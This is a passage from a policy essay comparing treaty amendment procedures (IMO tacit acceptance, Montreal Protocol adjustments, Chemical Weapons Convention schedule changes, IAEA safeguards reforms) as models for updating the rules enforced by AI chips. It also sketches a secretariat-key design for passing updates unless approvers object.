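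A baseline could also make k-of-n approval more acceptable, since an outvoted state could refuse the new rules and let its chips fall back to the baseline. Major states would still object to losing their frontier research. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the baseline had a security flaw, approvers could not repair it without the owners' cooperation. An owner who knew of such a flaw could let its chips expire on purpose.

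## Changes that take effect unless states object

Under k-of-n approval, a missing signature counts as a refusal. Several technical treaties instead count silence as consent, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Once a majority has adopted a change, it binds states unless enough of them object in time to block it, or a state objects to exempt itself. The best-known version comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

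### Why ratification is slow

For most treaties, diplomats agree on a text and each government then ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. An amendment usually goes through both stages again. According to IMO's *Conventions*, early shipping treaties let an amendment take effect only after a fixed share of members, usually two-thirds, had accepted it. That share becomes harder to reach as more countries join. The 1974 version of the safety treaty SOLAS could enter into force with 25 members, provided they had half the world's merchant fleet. If a treaty has 150 members, a two-thirds rule means that 100 governments must accept an amendment, even one that changes a single number.

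An amendment that states must explicitly accept can fail even if nobody opposes it, because a busy parliament has little reason to spend time on lifeboats or fire doors. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. They eventually wrote a new treaty that included the changes.

Amendments to the IMO's founding treaty still require acceptance by two-thirds of the members. Those adopted in 1991 took effect in 2008, and those adopted in 1993 took effect in 2002. Neither set was urgent, which probably explains part of the delay.

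Negotiators responded by dividing treaties into articles and annexes. The articles set out a treaty's purpose, main duties and institutions, and states can change them only with broad and explicit consent. The annexes contain numbers, lists and test methods, which states can change more easily.

### SOLAS and MARPOL

SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, covers the construction and equipment of merchant ships. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces the convention's amendment rules. Any member can propose a change to the technical annex, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) circulates the proposal at least six months before a committee considers it. The committee adopts the change if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it and at least a third of all members are present.

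A waiting period follows, normally two years, though the committee can shorten it to one. The change fails if more than a third of the members object during that time, or if the objectors have at least half the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every member that has not objected. A member that needs more time can exempt itself for a year. Members have a reason not to object, because other governments no longer have to accept certificates on that subject from an objector's ships.

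Changes to rules on ship structure normally apply only to new ships. A chip agreement would need a similar rule for any update that older hardware cannot run.

MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure, which appears in South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*. The waiting period can be as short as ten months, so a change can take effect 16 months after adoption. Objections from exactly a third of the members are enough to stop it. MARPOL also has two safeguards for states that don't want silence to count as consent. The committee can decide, when it adopts a change to an annex, that the change needs explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the members, whose fleets must make up half the world's shipping tonnage. Any member can also declare that a change to an annex will not bind it without its express approval.

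After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to add security rules for ships and ports to SOLAS. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. A recent MARPOL example is a zone in the North-East Atlantic where ships will have to burn fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulfur. *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (inforMARE, 2026) reports that the IMO's environment committee adopted the zone in spring 2026. The zone is due to enter into force on 1 September 2027, and its limits will apply a year later.

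### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. Under Article 2(9), its members can tighten those limits by an "adjustment", which no government has to ratify. The secretariat must send members the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may vote, and the adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

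Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes, at least 26 of them from developed countries, so the developing countries can't pass it alone. The original rule required support from countries that accounted for half of all consumption of the chemicals. Members replaced that condition with the double majority in an amendment whose text is published by UNEP, the UN's environment program. This removed a weighting that, like votes based on installed compute, favored the countries that the rules restricted most.

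An adjustment binds every member, normally starting six months after they receive formal notice. There is no period for objections, so a country that loses the vote must comply or leave the treaty. This is majority decision rather than tacit acceptance, but it also avoids the wait for ratifications.

In September 2007 members moved the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, forward by about ten years, and the adjustment took effect in May 2008. Adjustments can be large. The original treaty would only have halved the use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Two adjustments, in 1990 and 1992, turned that into a ban from 1996 in developed countries. Article 2(9) sets no range for such changes, but a guarantee processor could enforce one.

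Members of the Montreal Protocol can't use an adjustment to add a new chemical. They need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An equivalent rule for chips would let approvers change the compute limit quickly, but would not let them start restricting a new kind of work in the same way.

### Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Ordinary amendments are very hard to pass because a single opposing vote at the amendment conference defeats them. Article XV has a faster procedure for changes to the schedules, and for technical or administrative changes to most other parts of the annexes.

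A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The 41-member Executive Council then recommends that states adopt or reject it. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any state objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. An approved change binds all members, including any that objected, normally 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

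This procedure produced the first additions to the schedules. In October 2018, after a Novichok nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding chemicals of that type. Russia later made its own proposal. The Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019, but at least one state objected within the 90 days. The conference adopted versions of both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

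| Procedure | How states adopt a change | What can stop it afterwards | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, technical annex | Two-thirds of those voting | Objections from more than a third of members, or from half the world's tonnage | All members except objectors |
| MARPOL, annexes | Two-thirds of those voting | Objections from a third of members, or from half the world's tonnage | All except objectors and members that require their own express approval |
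| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups of countries | Nothing | All members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes | Recommendation by the Executive Council | One objection sends the change to a conference vote | All members |

### How much time the procedures save

SOLAS provides the best evidence that tacit acceptance speeds up amendments, because governments were making similar technical changes before and after they introduced it. None of the amendments adopted from 1966 to 1973 took effect, while the IMO says amendments now generally do so within 18 to 24 months. The other treaties are harder to compare because states use the faster procedures for easier changes. The HCFC adjustment took effect about eight months after adoption and the additions to the chemical schedules after about six, but some of that speed comes from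 the changes being easier.

Ratification can also be fairly quick if the treaty requires few countries to ratify an amendment. Members of the Montreal Protocol adopted an amendment on another group of refrigerants, HFCs, in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019 because only 20 of them had to ratify it. However, it bound only the countries that had ratified it, and the United States did not do so until 2022.

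Even the faster procedures would be slow for AI. If the compute used for frontier models doubles every six months, it grows more than sixfold in the 16 months that a MARPOL amendment takes at minimum. Much of that time is for shipowners to refit their vessels and governments to write laws, and a new parameter on a chip requires neither. A chip agreement could therefore use a much shorter period. Scher and colleagues try to keep their agreement flexible by limiting how many parties must consent to a change. Tacit acceptance could give a larger group some of the same speed.

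### The net-zero vote of October 2025

Tacit acceptance starts only after states have adopted a change, and they have not adopted the IMO's plan to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, would amend MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution. It would limit emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel and make ships that exceed the limit pay into a fund. The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 and met again in October to consider adopting it.

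Opponents then proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipping association, explains that this mattered because the draft contained fixed dates based on the 16-month minimum, with monitoring due to start on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance, nobody could have predicted when or whether the framework would take effect, and some duties might have applied to a time before it was in force.

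The committee never voted on that proposal. Saudi Arabia called for a year's adjournment, which passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The 49 votes against delay were 46 percent of those cast for or against, well short of the two-thirds needed for adoption, though some of the countries that voted for delay might have supported the framework.

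The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* points out that even if the framework had been adopted, states with more than half the registered tonnage could still have blocked it by objecting in writing. Shipowners often register their vessels in countries where they do little other business, and Liberia and Panama together have about three-tenths of the world's tonnage. Both opposed the framework in 2026, according to an observer cited in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). If a similar rule let states with half of all installed compute cancel a chip update, governments would have to decide whether a data center counted toward the share of the country that hosts it or of its owner's country.

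The dispute then spread to whether the framework belonged in Annex VI. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations thought compulsory payments fell outside that annex. Under MARPOL, a change to an annex must relate to its substance, and a new annex needs explicit acceptance. Because of this objection, the framework's supporters could have to return to the slow procedure.

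On 4 December 2026 members deferred the decision for a second time, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Talks will continue in 2027. A day earlier, Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) reported that the expected start had slipped from 2027 to 2029 and that negotiators were reopening emission targets they had already agreed on.

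The dispute also delayed changes that hardly anyone opposed. The North-East Atlantic zone was in the same package in October 2025, and the committee adopted it separately about six months later. If approvers put a disputed compute limit and a routine repair in one file, the dispute could delay the repair too.

The case suggests that a fast procedure works well for changes that few states care enough to fight. When the stakes are high, opponents contest the adoption vote, the choice of procedure and what belongs in the annex. For a country with leading AI developers, the stakes of a tenfold cut in the compute limit would be closer to those of the carbon price than to those of the sulfur zone, even though the cut may look like a technical change.

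### Why a chip cannot check for silence

Petrie and Aarne suggest that whether a chip accepts an update could depend on conditions other than signatures. One such condition is that no state has objected, but a chip can't test for this because its owner could deliver the update and withhold the objections.

Somebody else therefore has to collect the objections and, if there are too few to stop the update, sign a statement saying so. The chip can check that signature like any other. The IMO's Secretary-General already does something similar, receiving objections and telling governments which amendments have entered into force. If the Secretary-General made a mistake, governments could point to the objections and refuse to apply the amendment, but a chip would install the update even if the signed statement were false.

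### A design with a secretariat key

Suppose any update normally needs signatures from four of five approvers, A to E. For parameters within an agreed range, the approvers add a second route, which needs three signatures and a secretariat's certificate that no more than one approver has objected. The secretariat has its own private key, and every guarantee processor stores the matching public key. A proposal to lower the compute limit from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would go through these steps.

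1. A, B and C sign the file, which includes the new limit and the date on which a 60-day objection period begins.
2. The secretariat publishes the file and its hash on a public log and sends them to all five approvers.
3. An approver that objects signs a statement containing the hash. The secretariat posts the objection on the log and returns a signed, dated receipt.
4. After 60 days, the secretariat counts the objections. If there are two or more, it does nothing, and the update needs a fourth signature to pass.
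5. If there is at most one, the secretariat signs a certificate with the hash, the closing date and any objection it received.
6. Each guarantee processor checks the three signatures and the certificate, confirms that the new limit is within its range, and checks the dates against its own clock. It then accepts the update.

If E objects and D says nothing because it is holding an election, the update passes after 60 days. Under the ordinary rule, the update would have to wait for D.

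The gain could be considerable. As an invented example, suppose each approver independently has a 60 percent chance of signing within 60 days, a 30 percent chance of saying nothing and a 10 percent chance of objecting. The chance of getting four signatures in time is then 34 percent, while the chance of getting at least three signatures and no more than one objection is 66 percent.

As under MARPOL, a change would take effect on a set date unless enough states objected. The shipping treaties let an objector keep its old rules, but E's chips would need the new version as soon as their licenses required it, unless the agreement also allowed opt-outs. The effect would be closer to that of the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments bind even parties that objected.

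### What the holder of the key could do

If A, B and C want an update that D and E oppose, D and E have enough votes to block it under the ordinary rule. Under this procedure, a dishonest secretariat could ignore their objections and issue the certificate anyway, so its key could substitute for a fourth approver's signature. D and E's ability to block the update would depend on an official's honesty and ability to resist pressure from the government that hosts the secretariat.

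The secretariat could also refuse to certify an update that nobody had opposed. That would do less harm, because the approvers could still approve the update by the ordinary route. The secretariat would have a subtler influence through its control over timing. For example, it could publish a proposal just before a long holiday or send out so many at once that small teams of reviewers could not read them all.

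If the chips accepted the secretariat's certificate without approvers' signatures, the key holder could set every parameter to any value within its range. Requiring three signatures guards against this, though it slows the procedure down.

A, B and C could also help the secretariat cheat by signing a file with a false starting date. D and E might then hear about the update only when their chips needed it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must acknowledge the Council's recommendation within ten days, and chips could similarly require signed acknowledgments. But if every approver had to acknowledge a proposal, any of them could stop it by staying silent, which would defeat the purpose of letting changes take effect unless states object. Requiring acknowledgments from four of the five would be a compromise, since at least one of D and E would have seen the file.

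The approvers could divide the secretariat's key among seven officials from different countries, so that any five could sign. They could also keep the key in a tamper-responsive device that would not certify an update before the 60 days are over or after it has received two valid objections. Whoever controlled the device's connections could withhold objections from it, just as a data center owner can withhold them from a chip, but the approvers would have only one device to guard instead of thousands of data centers. Each approver could send a representative to deliver its objection in person and wait for the receipt.

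Two receipts from before the deadline would prove that a certificate was false. But if the update had raised the limit, a developer could already have started a larger training run by then. A 30-day delay between the certificate and the new limit would give D and E time to show their receipts. The approvers would still need a way to cancel the update, and an owner could withhold a cancellation message. The approvers could instead stop issuing licenses for the disputed version, if enough license signers agreed.

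Another design replaces the common key with a separate private key for each government. Each government would give its key to its own representative at the secretariat, with instructions to sign after 60 days unless the government objected. The chips would still require four of five signatures, so they would need no new code. No international official could consent on a government's behalf, and a dishonest representative could supply only one signature. But a government could secretly tell its representative never to sign without permission, which would make the procedure no faster than ordinary approval. Separate keys seem safer where the approvers distrust one another, while the common key seems more useful where the main problem is slow paperwork.

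### Objections at home

In many countries, the government needs parliament's approval before it accepts a new treaty obligation. But tacit acceptance can bind the country after a committee vote abroad that few members of parliament have heard of. A state's silence also may not mean that it consents. Its ministry may have missed the deadline, lacked anyone who understood the proposal, or preferred not to defend an unpopular rule in public.

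The usual reply is that parliament agreed to the procedure when it approved the original treaty. Parliament can also pass a law requiring the government to object to every change that parliament has not approved. If many member states of a chip agreement did this, changes would again need something close to ratification. MARPOL's express approval option has much the same effect for a single country.

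The United States has dealt with the problem partly through the Clean Air Act, which directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the national phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the Montreal Protocol adopts a faster schedule. American courts have been less willing to treat international decisions as law without that kind of authority. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce a decision by the Protocol's members about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The judges thought that enforcing it would raise constitutional doubts about giving an international body the power to make law. The case did not involve an adjustment under Article 2(9), so it doesn't settle whether Congress could accept changes to chip rules in advance.

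Defenders of tacit acceptance in shipping can also argue that national authorities still have to apply the rules. The IMO has no power to enforce its treaties, and each government sets the penalties for its own ships. This argument fails for chips that enforce the rules themselves, since no national authority has to act first.

A better reply for chips is to limit the silent procedure to parameters whose ranges each parliament has already approved. If a legislature has approved a compute limit anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a change within that range resembles a regulation issued under an existing law. Legislators might reasonably want a narrower range, since a tenfold difference could determine which of their country's companies can train frontier models.

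The length of the objection period would still be a problem. Sixteen months gives a parliament time to debate a change, while 60 days could fall entirely within a summer recess. Giving states longer to object to raising the limit than to lowering it would help somewhat, because developers can't easily undo a training run but can resume one that the chips have paused.

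## How the IAEA's safeguards rules have changed

Nuclear inspectors gain a new inspection right in a country only after its government agrees to it, which is nearly the opposite of tacit acceptance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, have become much stricter since the early 1970s, although the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires most of them, has not changed. The only amendments in force to the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, concern who sits on its governing board.

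### The Board, the Conference and the secretariat

Under the IAEA Statute, a 35-member Board of Governors runs the Agency. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members. These are the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country from any of eight regions that has none of the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for most regions. This keeps the leading nuclear countries on the Board year after year without giving them extra votes.

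Each governor has one vote. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and nearly everything else needs a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions don't count as votes, so if only the minimum of 24 governors attend, a resolution can pass by ten votes to nine with five abstentions.

The General Conference includes every member and meets once a year. It approves the budget, the choice of Director General and any amendment to the Statute, but on safeguards it can usually only make recommendations. The Director General serves a four-year term under the Board's control and heads the secretariat, which employs the inspectors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

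The IAEA's Statute lets it apply safeguards, including inspections, only to its own projects or where states ask for them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, under agreements they negotiate with the IAEA.

### The amendment of 1999

Any member can propose an amendment to the Statute. The Director General must circulate it at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve it, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. It then binds every member, including those that opposed it, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave the Agency.

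In October 1999 the Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 members. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 of the 120 acceptances needed as of June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* also lists Niger and Senegal, bringing the total to 70 by April 2026. Of those 70 governments, 41 had accepted by the end of 2004, and only 29 have since. At the recent rate of about two a year, the remaining 50 acceptances would take until about 2050.

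The number of acceptances needed also changes over time, because it is two-thirds of the current membership. The Agency had about 130 members in 1999, so 87 acceptances would have been enough then. Even with enough acceptances, the amendment by its own terms takes effect only after 90 percent of those voting, first on the Board and then at the Conference, have approved a list that assigns every member to a region. Assigning Israel will be awkward, because its neighbors have long kept it out of their regional group.

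The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment. All four are regularly designated members, so a larger Board would dilute their votes without making their seats any safer. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Canada are in the same position and had all accepted the amendment by the end of 2001.

Earlier amendments that changed the Board took effect faster, one from 1970 in under three years and one from 1984 in about five. A second amendment from 1999, which would let the Agency budget for two years at a time, has not taken effect either, according to the IAEA. Hardly anyone has a strong reason to oppose it, which suggests that neglect is as much of an obstacle as opposition.

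### The model agreement of 1971

The NPT requires safeguards agreements but leaves out most of the detail. In 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all members, to work out what the agreements should contain, and about 50 states took part. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted light inspections that would not expose commercial secrets. The Board approved the committee's text in April 1971 and asked the Director General to use it as the basis for negotiations. Diplomats still call the text by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

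Each government still had to conclude its own agreement, because the Board's approval of the model did not bind any state. These agreements usually copied most of the model's text, and the Board approved them one by one. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that all but four of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had such a comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024. Two of the four, Guinea and Somalia, brought theirs into force in 2026, according to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

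States also kept control over what counts as nuclear material. The Statute defines the term but lets the Board add materials by a simple majority. Adding a material resembles changing a parameter on a chip, except that under INFCIRC/153, an addition applies to a state only once that state accepts it. The Board considered neptunium in 1999 because a bomb could in principle be made from it, but settled for voluntary reporting and did not change the definition.

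### Iraq and Programme 93+2

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret weapons program, part of it at a site that routine inspections already covered. The routine inspections followed declared material through agreed points in each facility, so they had little chance of finding anything Iraq had not declared.

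The Board started with powers it already had. In February 1992 it confirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections at undeclared places, a right in the 1971 text that inspectors had hardly used. North Korea refused such an inspection a year later. The Board also called on states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a facility, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This rule belongs in the technical arrangements attached to each agreement, so each government had to accept it separately. Iran did so in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule. The IAEA maintains that a state can't make that change alone.

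In 1993 the secretariat began a wider review, which it called Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to deliver proposals within two years. The review found that inspectors could take some new measures under the existing agreements, such as checking for traces of uranium by wiping surfaces at places they already visited. The Board took note of those measures in June 1995, and the secretariat began to introduce them. Inspectors needed new legal authority to visit places with no declared nuclear material.

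A second open committee therefore drafted the Model Additional Protocol, and the Board approved it in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Under the Protocol, states give the Agency information about nuclear research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and ways to verify that information. They also agree to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to the American nonprofit NTI (2021). The Protocol's purpose, according to an IAEA booklet, is to provide assurance about both declared and undeclared material.

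No government had to sign the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the Board approved Australia's and Armenia's versions on the same day in September 1997. Australia's took effect that December and Armenia's in 2004. Algeria got the Board's approval in 2004, signed in 2018 and still had no Protocol in force at the end of 2024.

The IAEA counted 144 states with Protocols in force in mid-2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, raising the total to at least 146. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. Six of the states with Protocols, India and the five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers, negotiated versions that differ significantly from the model.

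### Closing an exemption

From the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material could add a small quantities protocol to their safeguards agreements, which suspended most of the inspection rules. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work, this looked dangerous, because a state with such a protocol didn't have to give the Agency an initial report on its material. Inspectors therefore had no good way to check that the state qualified.

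The secretariat proposed a remedy in 2005. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* recounts that the Board decided the original protocol was a weakness in the system and approved a new standard text, which requires the initial report and restores the right to inspect. The Board could stop offering the original version to new applicants, but states that already had it kept it until they agreed to a change.

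States adopted the changes slowly. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* lists amendments for Antigua and Barbuda in 2012, Andorra in 2013 and Afghanistan in 2016. In 2024, five more states switched to the amended text and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol, which left 15 states on the original text almost 20 years after the Board's decision.

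The IAEA puts some pressure on those 15 by no longer drawing any conclusion about whether their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can do this without any state's permission. Under a verification-based chip agreement, governments could similarly refuse to treat attestations from a state's chips as evidence of compliance if that state kept an old ruleset.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

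A later reform, the state-level concept, came from the secretariat's own planning. Inspectors had traditionally followed fixed criteria for each type of facility. Under the new approach, the secretariat would look at a country as a whole, use all the information it had, and concentrate on the ways that country might try to get material for a bomb. It had planned inspections this way for some states since the early 2000s, and by 2012 it intended to do so for all states with safeguards agreements.

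Russia led the objections to the change, which nobody had clearly authorized, and several developing countries shared its concerns. Critics feared that intelligence from rival governments would determine where inspectors went, and that officials would treat countries differently for political reasons. Supporters answered that under fixed criteria, inspectors had wasted effort on low-risk facilities, and that the criteria had failed in Iraq.

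In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Director General to report to the Board on the state-level concept. His August 2013 report did not satisfy the critics. In a longer report a year later, he stated that the concept created no new rights or obligations for either states or the agency, and listed six objective factors that the secretariat would use to distinguish between states. The Board took note of this report in September 2014 without approving it, and the secretariat continued to apply the concept. By the late 2010s it had drawn up state-level plans for more than 100 states without requiring any of them to sign anything.

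The closest equivalent on AI chips is an update to a classifier meant to detect forbidden training. But the IAEA's critics could at least demand an explanation while inspections continued. A wrong suspicion also led only to more questions, while on an enforcing chip it would stop the work.

### From consensus to votes

The Board can approve a model text, interpret powers it already has and report a state to the Security Council without that state's consent, but it can't give inspectors a new right in a country whose agreement doesn't contain it. This is a good reason for its custom of deciding by consensus. If the Board had adopted the Additional Protocol by 18 votes to 17, the governments that voted against it would have had an excuse never to sign. Supporters of a stricter rule had to persuade the doubters at some point, so it made sense to do it before the Board decided.

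Accusations against a single country, by contrast, don't require anyone to sign a new agreement. The Board voted on North Korea in 1993. In September 2005 it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

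The IAEA's Board has since voted on Iran regularly. It again found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. It passed further resolutions in November 2025 (NIAC, *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency*) and June 2026 (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). In September 2026 it reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

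| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran was in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must account for its enriched uranium and open its bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must provide full information on its material and the access to verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | The Director General must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

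All four resolutions passed easily despite the abstentions, but abstaining from a chip update would have the same effect as refusing it. If an update needed signatures from two-thirds of 35 approvers, or 24, even the 23 votes of September 2026 would have been one too few.

Russia and China voted against the September resolution and called it legally baseless. Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Board had acted without consensus, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Resolution, Warns It Facilitates Ultimate Collapse of Non-Proliferation Regime*. At the General Conference that month, delegates failed to agree on any of the five resolutions that normally set the secretariat's priorities, including one on safeguards, according to the Russian mission, cited in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The Conference did adopt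 an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, as Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports.

The votes have not got inspectors back into the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA stated that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Before the strikes it calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, fairly close to the 90 percent suitable for a bomb, and nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to it. At a Security Council meeting in October, the Director General had asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor,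 *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Russia and China can veto any action by the Security Council.

It is hard to tell how much the votes contributed to the loss of access. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, Israel began attacking Iran a day after the June 2025 resolution, and the United States later joined. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes and says it can't safely admit inspectors to the damaged sites. The effect of the November 2025 vote is clearer, because Iran responded by ending an agreement on resuming inspections that it had reached with the Agency in Cairo two months earlier.

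### Inspection rights and chip updates

A government can refuse a stricter IAEA rule at two points. It can decline to sign, as dozens of states have done with the Additional Protocol. If it signs, it can still keep inspectors out, although this breaks its agreement and may bring sanctions. A new inspection right only changes what inspectors may ask for, and they still need the government to issue visas and let them into sites.

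Under a ruleset-based chip agreement, a state would give its main consent at the start, when it accepted the list of approvers and the number of signatures an update needs. After that, updates with enough signatures would change what its machines do. The Additional Protocol has reached about three-quarters of the states with safeguards agreements in 29 years. If it had been an update that a majority of the Board could sign, and every nuclear facility had needed a license that required the latest version, all of those states would have had it within months.

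The drawback of that speed is that approvers with enough signatures to change everyone's chips would have much less reason to listen to an outvoted state. The Board's majority accommodated reluctant states because it needed their signatures later. The secretariat did not need signatures for the state-level concept, but it still depended on governments' cooperation and spent two years answering Russia's questions. The IAEA's record is therefore weak evidence of how a majority would behave if its decisions took effect automatically.

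Designers could restore the second consent by making a chip accept an update only with signatures from four of five approvers and from the government of the country where the chip was first installed. Each state could then decide whether to accept updates for its own chips, as it decides whether to accept the Additional Protocol. But the process could become just as slow, and it would leave different countries under different rules. Like a unanimity requirement, it would also let a state block updates that would restrain it.

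A verification-based agreement is closer to the IAEA's situation, because a state can keep its old ruleset and accept the suspicion that follows. Chips could report more reliably than inspectors who are denied access, but their owner could still disconnect them. Other governments would then know that they had lost sight of something but not what it was, as with Iran's bombed sites.

### The IAEA as a model

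Aarne and Petrie argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip regime would eventually need an international body. The body would standardize the device, oversee production, keep a register of chip factories and data centers, and decide which chips are powerful enough to matter. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating and probably report it to the body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

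The IAEA provides some evidence that rivals can sustain such an institution. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged from the start, and the United States, Russia and China all still sit on its Board despite their disputes over Iran. The IAEA's safeguards rules also expanded without anyone renegotiating the NPT, because the treaty stated a general duty and left the methods to texts that were easier to replace. A chip agreement could copy how the IAEA fills its Board, by reserving seats for the countries most advanced in AI hardware and electing the rest by region. This would avoid an argument over weighted votes. However, the IAEA's outgoing Board chooses who gets the reserved seats, so under the same rule newcomers would depend on the judgment of existing members.

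The state-level dispute shows a risk in the role that Aarne and Petrie give to intelligence agencies. Governments will share secrets with an international body only if they can hide their sources, and an accused state will then say that the evidence is invented. This leads to an argument on the IAEA Board, but if the same evidence persuaded approvers to tighten a ruleset for AI chips, the new rules could stop a data center whose owner had never seen the evidence.

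The nuclear case is also easier in one respect, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. For decades the IAEA has estimated that a state would need roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, for a first weapon. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster. If the compute used for frontier models doubled every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years, which is how long the IAEA took to get from the discoveries in Iraq to a text that states could begin to sign.

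The most serious objection is that the NPT requires safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and choose which civilian facilities to offer. Much of the IAEA's success has therefore depended on powerful states supporting rules that mainly restrict others. A chip agreement would have to restrict the United States and China first, because they have the leading developers. Scher and colleagues expect that those two could bring in almost everyone else, which is plausible given their influence. But in the IAEA's history, neither country has accepted the inspections that it demands of others.

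## Setting compute thresholds by formula or by negotiation

A limit on training compute weakens even if nobody changes it, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Chips that enforced the same limit for several years would allow models far more capable than the approvers intended.

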